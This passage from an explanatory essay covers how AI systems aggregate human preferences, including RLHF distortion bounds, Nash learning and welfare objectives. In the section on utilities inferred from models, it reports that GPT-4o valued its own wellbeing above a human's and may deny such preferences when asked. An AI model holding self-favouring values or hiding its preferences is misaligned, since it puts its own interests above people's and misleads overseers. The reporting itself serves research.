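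The researchers then trained an allocation policy on the respondents' average weights and tested it in a simulation of US heart transplants from April to December 2019. It achieved 95 per cent of the score possible with perfect foresight. The current US rules achieved 66 per cent, but they were not designed to maximise this score, which was based on the respondents' weights. A policy that gave each heart to the patient with the most years to gain achieved 92 per cent, so the other weights added little to the total score, though they did change who got hearts. Under the learned policy, 66.2 per cent of patients from disadvantaged communities received a transplant, compared with 60.8 per cent under the life-years policy.

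### Learning how pleasant a situation is

The car and heart systems learn opinions about what should happen, but a utilitarian machine needs a measure of how well things go for each person. In *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tried to teach language models such a measure. Their ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples drawn from several moral theories, and its utilitarianism task contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios.

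Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, judging from the viewpoint of a typical American. In one pair, biting into a sour apple ranks above biting into a capsule of laundry detergent. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers threw out any set with substantial disagreement. A model then learned to give each scenario a number, and it passed a test pair if it gave the more pleasant scenario the higher number.

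Hendrycks and colleagues described the performance of the models they tested as low but promising. Those models, such as BERT, had to train on the examples first, and their scores are now outdated. Current language models handle comparisons as simple as the one between the apple and the detergent without special training.

Even a perfect score wouldn't provide the welfare numbers a utilitarian needs, because the test checks only their order. One model might give the sour apple −1 and the detergent −5, while another gives them −1 and −50, and both would pass. Suppose a program must choose between ten people biting sour apples and one person biting detergent. The apples are worse under the first model's numbers (−10 in total, against −5), but the detergent is worse under the second's (−50, against −10). No pair in the task compares ten small harms to different people with one large harm.

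The filtering made the labels reliable by removing the disagreements that a designer most needs to settle. Almost everyone would rather eat the apple, but workers might well have disagreed about whether a quiet evening alone is more pleasant than a party, and the researchers would then have discarded that pair. By asking about pleasantness, the researchers had also chosen hedonism over preference utilitarianism.

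### Adding or multiplying

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people favour combining welfare by a utilitarian sum or by the product of everyone's benefits, also called Nash welfare. The researchers treat the product as a contractualist rule because it models what bargainers might agree to.

Participants imagined advising a local health department. They saw three proposals, which differed in how much they would help each of three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". Depending on the scenario, the benefits were shorter waits, less travel, lower costs or longer lives. In the main set, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. For example, one proposal might give the groups 101, 101 and 1, and another might give each group 51. The first has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

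Some participants saw bar charts, where the proposal with the highest sum had the largest area. Others saw boxes, where the proposal with the highest product had the largest volume. The table covers scenarios where the two rules disagreed. Each row has 216 responses, and the remaining responses went to the third proposal.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
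|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

The product beat the sum in every condition, even when the chart made the sum easier to see. It also beat a rule that maximises the benefit to the worst-off group, and a sum with a penalty for inequality, however large the penalty. The result without charts is less secure, because when the product and the sum favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of responses picked it, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

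Moore and colleagues conclude that people find the contractualist rule more intuitive than the usual utilitarian default. A utilitarian can reasonably reply that the participants compared days, minutes, years and dollars, none of which is welfare. If each extra dollar saved helps a group less than the last, someone who adds up welfare may also prefer 51 for everyone. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so the experiment can't distinguish a contractualist from a utilitarian who thinks welfare rises with the logarithm of the benefit. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged people to give every group something.

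The zero point matters here too. If every group already had 100 units and the program multiplied the resulting totals instead of the gains, 201 × 201 × 101 would be greater than 151 × 151 × 151, and the product would rank the two options in the same order as the sum.

How often the choice between adding and multiplying matters depends on the decisions. In existing datasets, Moore and colleagues found that the two rules disagreed in less than 2 per cent of cases (89 of 12,600 from Moral Machine and 1,521 of 98,694 from Value Kaleidoscope, a system that lists the values for and against an action). When they generated scenarios with random benefits from 1 to 101, the rules disagreed about 17 per cent of the time.

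They gave the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of each rule's steps. GPT-4, the best of them, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But on the main set, when both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 did no better than chance in three of the four conditions. A designer who had looked only at cases where the rules disagreed would have thought that GPT-4 combined benefits much as people do. Those models are now old, but checking cases where the rules agree is still useful for newer ones.

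### Utility functions inferred from models' choices

Researchers have also asked language models about their own preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two events at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They also swapped the order of the options, so that a model would be counted as having no preference if it always answered "A".

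They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Each event x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

If one set of utilities predicts choices that the researchers did not use to fit it, the model's preferences are close to a single consistent ranking. The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

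To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues used events that differ in quantity, such as different numbers of lives in different countries. They fitted a curve for each good,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

and calculated how many units of one good give the same utility as some amount of another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. They also implied that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues say that the same model may deny such preferences when someone asks about them directly.

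These curves are not utilitarian, even apart from nationality. On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10, so 90 additional lives count no more than nine. If the curves for two countries have different slopes, the exchange rate also changes with the number of lives at stake, so a single figure such as ten to one can't describe every case.

The finding that models rank events consistently has held up. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on religions, animals, countries and policies with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. However, those choices were answers to direct questions, and the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap" between such preferences and what models do.

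Exchange rates are much less stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked models for the same comparisons in different deployment contexts, such as a school, a vlog or Reddit. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. A difference that large can easily change a decision. In the earlier example of Persons 1 and 2, raising the rate by that factor, from 5 to 12.35, changes the top-ranked option from X to Y.

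Rankings involving human life were among the least stable. In the school context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for two regions in the vlog context and for none in any other context. The ranking elicited without any context was the second most unusual of all, so leaving out the context doesn't reveal a truer ranking. A figure such as ten American lives for one Japanese life therefore describes a model in one setting, and a designer would have to decide which setting should count.

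Rewording questions can similarly change the values inferred for ordinary purchases. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred how much models would pay for a better view, a higher floor or access to a club, and then paraphrased the questions. GPT-4o's values changed somewhat, and in one run its value for a higher floor fell almost to zero. Llama's values were the least stable.

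Some designers use language models to turn a person's description of what they want into numbers, which could spare people from answering 40 questions about heart policies. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single dollar-based utility can reproduce the numbers that models give. If a model estimates that one offer is worth $300 to someone and another is worth $220, it should also estimate that the person would need $80 to accept the second offer instead of the first. The models' judgements are inconsistent, so a program that used them could rank the offers differently depending on which question its designer had asked.

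### A consistent ranking can still be wrong

If a model ranked events consistently in every context and wording, its utility function would describe its choices well, but the choices could still be bad. Multiplying every utility by −1 would reverse the ranking and put every disaster above every rescue. A model that chose by the reversed ranking would have just as few preference cycles, and a fitted utility function would predict its choices just as accurately. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't rule out such preferences either, because someone who wants as much suffering as possible can satisfy all of them.

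Inconsistency is still a fault. If a model's ranking of two deaths depends on whether the user is a school or a vlogger, at least one of its answers must be wrong, unless that difference matters morally. Consistency tests can rule out some rankings, but many terrible ones will pass.

Rankings learned from people have a better claim to accuracy, because combining many answers can cancel out individual errors. Noothigattu and colleagues expect aggregation to remove much of the noise in the Moral Machine data. If 101 people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of judging a case correctly, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right in the first case and wrong in the second, and we can't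 tell from the data alone which case applies.

There is also a democratic argument that people have a right to help decide rules that affect them, even if they decide badly. This argument supports a ranking only if the right people took part and knew what they were deciding. Moral Machine's creators set up the website to study how people judge such dilemmas, so its visitors weren't choosing a policy for cars.

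Agreement among language models about the value of a life is weak evidence that the value is right, because the models may have learned it from the same sources. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger, and suggest that overlapping training text is a driving factor. Companies also train models on pooled human comparisons.

Mazeika and colleagues propose replacing the utilities they found in language models with those of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates on behalf of the public. They simulated an assembly from US census profiles and trained a model to match its preferences, which reduced the model's political bias. A real assembly could give reasons for its ranking, and other people could dispute them. But the designers would still have to decide which country's citizens to select, and that choice could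 greatly affect how the assembly weighs American lives against Japanese ones.

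## What training on pooled comparisons adds up, 2023 to 2026

Companies that build chatbots already combine many people's preferences when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. This method takes a language model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it further towards answers that people prefer:

1. **Collect comparisons.** The model writes several answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better of two.
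2. **Fit a reward model.** A second program learns to give each answer a number, its reward. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, one answer beats another with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is its lead in reward. A lead of 0 means a 50 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 1 means 73 per cent. The program looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most likely.
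3. **Train the language model.** Training makes answers with high rewards more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the reference model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) treat DPO and training with a separate reward model as equivalent in their analysis.

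The formula in step 2 describes a single person whose choices are slightly random. When thousands of people with different views supply the comparisons, the fitted rewards may match nobody's preferences. Gölz and colleagues call the person who would hold those preferences a "mythical" user. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the method treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared view. If the annotators want different things, fitting one set of rewards decides whose preferences prevail. The fitting is then an aggregation function, but because it came with a statistical formula, no designer had to compare it with the sum or leximin before using it.

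### Counting wins

In the basic setting, with unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by the share of their comparisons that they win. This voting rule is called the Borda count. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. The predicted share rises with the answer's reward, so an answer that wins a larger share must have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo used the same equation to rate tournament players in 1929, and researchers restated the result for RLHF in 2023.

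The Borda count is the scoring rule from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, where Y came first among five voters only because Z was on the list. The same thing could happen if those voters were annotators comparing answers, with three ranking them X, Y, Z and two ranking them Y, Z, X. If every pair came up equally often, Y would win 70 per cent of its comparisons and X 60 per cent, so Y would get the highest reward.

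All five annotators rank Z just below Y, so Z could be a clumsier paraphrase of Y. Language models often produce such near-copies, and how many reach the annotators depends on how the company samples and filters answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone first has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

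Data cleaning can also change the aggregation function. Many companies reduce the annotators' choices on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats by majority vote. With the same five annotators, X beats both Y and Z by three to two, so X now comes first.

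Real reward models also can't give every answer its own reward, because they have to score answers that nobody has compared. They calculate rewards from features of the text, and this can violate even the Pareto principle. As a crude example, suppose a reward model scores answers only by multiplying their length by some number. Everyone prefers a 110-word answer to a 100-word one, and prefers either to a 500-word one. The best fit makes the number negative, because that gets both comparisons with the 500-word answer right, but it also ranks the 100-word answer above the 110-word one, which nobody prefers. More flexible models can more easily avoid such mistakes, but researchers have proved that the mistakes can still occur in models much more flexible than this one.

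### Strong and weak preferences

A utilitarian would want the reward model to rank answers by average utility, but the Borda count can fail to do this even when there are only two answers. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer X by 0.1 on a common scale, and 40 per cent prefer Y by 0.9. The Borda count ranks X first because most people prefer it, although Y's average utility is higher by 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.30.

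How decisively people choose affects which answer wins more comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, a temperature parameter β multiplies each person's difference in utility between two answers, so a higher β makes choices less random.

| β | People who prefer X choose it | People who prefer Y choose X | X's share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 29% | 43% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | **53%** |
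| No randomness | 100% | 0% | **60%** |

At a β of 5, people who slightly prefer X often choose Y, and this inconsistency shows that their preference is weak. At a β of 20, they choose X almost as consistently as the others choose Y, and the reward model ranks X first. The top-ranked option switches from Y to X at a β of about 16, so more careful annotators can make the final ranking worse.

Step 3 can turn a small lead into near certainty. X's 53 per cent share corresponds to a reward lead of 0.11. If the reference model writes X and Y equally often and the penalty for departing from it has the same weight as the reward, the trained model will write X 53 per cent of the time. Cutting the penalty's weight to a tenth raises X's share to 76 per cent, and cutting it to a fiftieth raises the share to more than 99 per cent.

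*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Seventy per cent of people prefer one option by 1, and the rest prefer the other by M. With a β of 1, the first option wins 51 per cent of comparisons whether M is 10 or 100, because the minority chooses the other option almost every time in both cases. The average loss from choosing the first option is 2.3 when M is 10 and 29.3 when M is 100.

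They also show that, under certain conditions, RLHF weights each person's preferences by the average variance of that person's choices, so people who choose more consistently count for less. The Moral Machine system, which used the same kind of data but fitted a separate model to each voter, erred in the opposite direction by giving those people more weight.

### How much average utility training can lose

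Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion. They divide the highest average utility any permitted policy (a rule that gives each answer a probability) could achieve by the average utility the trained model achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 10 means people may get only a tenth of the average utility they could have had.

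If people in the example get no utility from the answer they like less, X has an average utility of 0.06 and Y has 0.36. A model that always writes X therefore has a ratio of 6.

Gölz and colleagues compare standard training with Nash learning from human feedback. The Nash method searches for a policy that no other permitted policy beats, on average, in head-to-head comparisons of their answers. It doesn't assign rewards to the answers. If one answer beats every other, the policy always chooses it. If the majorities among three answers form a cycle with equal margins, as in the three-voter example before Arrow's theorem, the policy chooses each answer a third of the time.

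| Method | Distortion if any policy is allowed | Distortion if the policy must stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

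The exact bound for Nash learning is

(β/2) × (eᵝ + 1)/(eᵝ − 1),

which is 1.08 when β is 1, about 2.5 when it is 5 and about 10 when it is 20. The proof uses one inequality. If someone's utilities for two answers are u and v, both between 0 and 1, the first answer's winning margin is at most (β/2)u − tv, where t = (eᵝ − 1)/(eᵝ + 1). Averaging over everyone gives a similar limit for two policies. The Nash policy doesn't lose to the best policy, so its margin is at least zero. The best policy's average utility can therefore be at most (β/2)/t times as high, which is the bound.

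Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it doesn't help the minority in the example. At a β of 20, X beats Y by 53 to 47, so Nash learning also selects X and loses the same factor of 6.

### Why comparisons can't recover the average

No way of processing those comparisons would have helped. If everybody preferred X by 0.006, X would win the same 53 per cent, so a program that received only the totals couldn't distinguish a population that is nearly indifferent from one in which 40 per cent badly want Y.

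*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) sets out the construction that Gölz and colleagues used to prove the limit for all methods. In an example with a β of 5, about 20 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The rest value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. A has an average utility of 0.20, and every other answer has 0.08. But the few people who strongly prefer A exactly balance the many who slightly prefer the others, so every comparison comes out 50–50. A program trained only on these comparisons has to guess which answer is A, and with a hundred answers it will usually guess wrong.

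Asking each person more questions can help if the method keeps track of who answered what. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first has higher Nash welfare. One comparison per person gives a 50–50 split, as it would if everyone were indifferent. If people answered two similar questions, those with real preferences would tend to take the same side both times, while indifferent people would do so only half the time. Under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to recover their whole distribution, and a designer could then maximise the sum, the product or any other function of people's utilities. RLHF and Nash learning usually pool the answers and lose this information, so the limit of about β/2 still applies to them.

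The benchmark of average utility also depends on an interpersonal comparison. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and use the same β for everyone, so people who choose equally consistently count as caring equally. Suppose instead that the 60 per cent who prefer X do so by 0.9, but answer carelessly, with a β of about 2.2. They would still choose X 88 per cent of the time and the data would look exactly the same, but average utility would now favour X by 0.18. Whether RLHF made a mistake depends on whether hesitation shows a weak preference or a lack of attention, and we can't tell which from the comparisons.

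### When the comparisons match the model

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traced the exponential losses in the table to a mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and the answers that the reference model writes. Those losses had made RLHF look like a poor choice for a utilitarian. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

The example of the five annotators shows why a mismatch matters. If most comparisons pit an answer against Z, then Y wins nearly all of its comparisons and X wins about 60 per cent. But if the reference model almost never writes Z, the model will be choosing between X and Y. Comparisons with Z provide little information about that choice, and most of the annotators prefer X to Y.

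Oko and colleagues analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards before step 3. They find that, in a representative case, distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B is the logarithm of the largest ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the reference model. B is 2.3 if that ratio is at most 10 and 6.9 if it can reach 1,000, so a mismatch a hundred times larger only triples the bound. When both answers in every comparison come from the reference model, the distortion is at most a constant times β. This matches the growth rate of the best possible method, though the constant may be larger than one half.

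A company can therefore avoid the worst losses by having annotators compare its own model's answers instead of reusing comparisons of another model's answers. This also removes most of the reason to think that Nash learning is much safer. Some loss still comes from the comparisons themselves. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, in its summary for general readers, describes a model trained on matched data as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". That description is reasonable when β is small, but when β is 20, RLHF with matched data still chooses X in the two-answer example and loses five sixths of the available utility.

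### Following the majority on every pair

Aouad and colleagues change how the reward model is trained. The usual method penalizes a wrong prediction more heavily the further it scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. Their sign estimator penalizes all wrong predictions equally, so the best fit is the ranking that agrees with as many choices as possible.

This ranking provably matches average utility if people's disagreements are symmetric, meaning that for any departure from the average preference, the opposite departure is equally common. The majority on each pair then prefers the answer with the higher average utility. Ordinary RLHF can still go wrong because it is trained to reproduce the size of every majority with one set of features.

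The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one to the other, and the researchers treated utilities fitted to these estimates as the truth. The angle between the learned weights and the true average weights, which is 0° for a perfect match, fell from 63° under RLHF to 41° under the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12 per cent to 8 per cent. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts people into two, three or five types and needs to know who made each choice.

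The simulated people's preferences didn't satisfy the symmetry condition exactly, so the method can work with some asymmetry. But their disagreements were mild, with two people's chances of preferring an answer typically differing by 10 percentage points, and a language model supplied their opinions. The method also fails on the example that opens the paper's case against RLHF, in which 70 per cent slightly prefer one option and 30 per cent strongly prefer the other. Disagreement there isn't symmetric, and the sign estimator also picks the first option, which gets 51 per cent of the choices. The method therefore suits populations whose strong feelings are spread evenly on both sides, which a designer can't confirm from single anonymous comparisons.

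### Different answers for different groups

All these methods give everyone the same policy. A chatbot often doesn't need to, because giving one user an answer doesn't stop it from giving another user a different one. If half the users want a short answer and half want a long one, any single policy satisfies half of them on average, while a chatbot that has each user's preference can satisfy everyone.

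In October 2026 Brodkey and colleagues published a method that uses what a company knows about its users' groups. These groups can overlap, since someone may be a parent, an expert and over 60. If they didn't, one could run Nash learning on each group separately. Training separately for every combination of ten such traits would mean up to 1,024 groups with few comparisons in each. Their algorithm keeps only one policy for each of the ten groups. It answers each user with a mixture of the policies for that user's groups, and updates those policies after each comparison. They prove that, with enough comparisons, the Nash bound holds for every group at once. For a group whose members share a favourite answer, distortion can approach 1.

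They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They gave the algorithm one simulated comparison per person and used the ratings to measure the results. The groups were everyone together and five others, defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in the roles of 16 different people.

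| Average distortion for the worst-served group | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that depends on group | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, same policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random, without training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, Nash learning raised the population's average utility but left the worst-served group worse off than a random choice would have. A company that measured only this average would have counted the result as progress. The two studies are small and exploratory, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement, partly from a sample of the ratings. The guarantee protects only groups named in advance. It also compares each group with the best policy for that group, so it doesn't specify how to trade one group's gains against another's.

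### Welfare as a linear objective

A kidney can go to only one patient, so giving each group its own answer doesn't work for allocating kidneys. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for decisions that affect several people. The method starts by describing each option with a list of features, and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features.

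Suppose a charity's program must send each donation either to a distant food bank or to a nearby one. The distant one scores 4 points higher on need and 2 points lower on ease of delivery. Ann cares only about need and Ben only about ease, each with a weight of 1. The program's impact is the average change in each feature compared with tossing a coin. Always choosing the distant food bank has an impact of (2, −1), because a coin would have sent half the donations there anyway. Each person's welfare is the impact multiplied by that person's weights, so Ann gets 2 and Ben gets −1.

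A program may have billions of parameters that affect welfare in complicated ways, but welfare depends linearly on the program's impact, so doubling the impact doubles everyone's gains and losses. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the program faces finitely many kinds of decision, the possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, like a cut gemstone. Maximising a weighted sum of people's welfare then means finding the point of this shape furthest in one direction, a standard problem called linear optimisation. Each impact inside the shape corresponds to one setting of the parameters that matter for those decisions, so a designer can choose the consequences first and then find a program that produces them.

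The same calculation can include limits on harm. If the charity weights Ann and Ben equally, it should always choose the distant food bank. If it also requires that nobody's welfare fall below −0.5, the best program sends 75 per cent of donations to the distant food bank, which gives Ann 1 and Ben −0.5. Without the floor, this split would be as good as any other if Ben's weight were twice Ann's, because the two food banks would then tie. In general, a floor raises the weights of people who would otherwise fall below it and leaves the other weights unchanged.

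A floor sets a minimum for a person's total over all decisions, so it still allows large losses in some of them. If half the charity's decisions were about something else that mattered only to Ben, and the program always decided them his way, those gains could fully offset the long drives.

In their framework, a program trained with RLHF has the same impact as one that answers each question by picking a random annotator and copying that person's choice. This holds if the training questions match those the program will face and the trained model chooses with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. In the earlier example with a β of 20, the program would write X 53 per cent of the time, for an average utility of about 0.20, compared with 0.36 for always writing Y.

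Copying a random person has the advantage over adding up utilities that nobody gains by lying, because exaggerating doesn't raise an annotator's chance of being picked. When a program adds up utilities, Ben could protect himself by overstating how much he hates long drives. But the random method can lose nearly all the available welfare when a few people care intensely and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite, the case utilitarians most want the sum to handle. A designer has to choose between measuring the strength of people's preferences and removing their reason to exaggerate it.

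### Kidneys, food, chatbot answers and trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried the methods on existing records of people's choices about who should get a kidney, where to send donated food, which of two chatbot answers is better, and how to resolve the Moral Machine dilemmas. They fitted weights to each participant's own choices and calculated how each participant would fare under several programs.

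The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. Some of them would have been worse off than if the program had chosen at random, whether it maximised total utility, followed RLHF or copied a random person. Floors on each person's utility removed these harms, but average utility fell further as the floors rose. Most of that drop came from a small number of people whose wishes could be met only with a large loss of utility for everyone else.

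People in the kidney and food data mostly agreed about which features were good but differed in how much they cared about them, while people in the chatbot and Moral Machine data often wanted opposite things. Copying a random person still lost only a limited part of the possible welfare in all four datasets, because none of them had the small, intense minority that makes this method fail badly. At high levels of choice consistency, copying a random person also spread welfare most evenly among the participants.

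As with the Moral Machine car, "welfare" in these tests means how well the program's choices fit a participant's opinions, so a floor on welfare doesn't protect a patient waiting for a kidney. With a chatbot, this measure is closer to the welfare of the people affected, because the person with the opinion is often the one who reads the answer.

### What the designer still chooses

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's aggregation theorem in support of a weighted sum, but neither the theorem nor their method specifies the weights. They argue that setting the weights and floors concentrates power in whoever sets them, but that companies using RLHF already set weights through their choice of annotators. A small change in the mix of annotators can change which answer wins. In the two-answer example with a β of 20, X wins if 60 per cent of the annotators prefer it, but Y wins if only 55 per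 cent prefer X.

The designer also chooses the features. If the charity's list left out ease of delivery, the calculation would exclude Ben's objection, and the program would report that the distant food bank harmed nobody. The guarantees hold only for preferences that the features can express and for decisions like those the designer expected the program to handle.

Floors need a starting point from which to measure harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a coin toss, so with a floor of zero, the charity would send half its donations to each food bank. If the charity now sends everything to the nearby food bank and measured harm from that practice instead, any donation to the distant one would make Ben worse off, so a floor of zero would keep every donation where it goes today.
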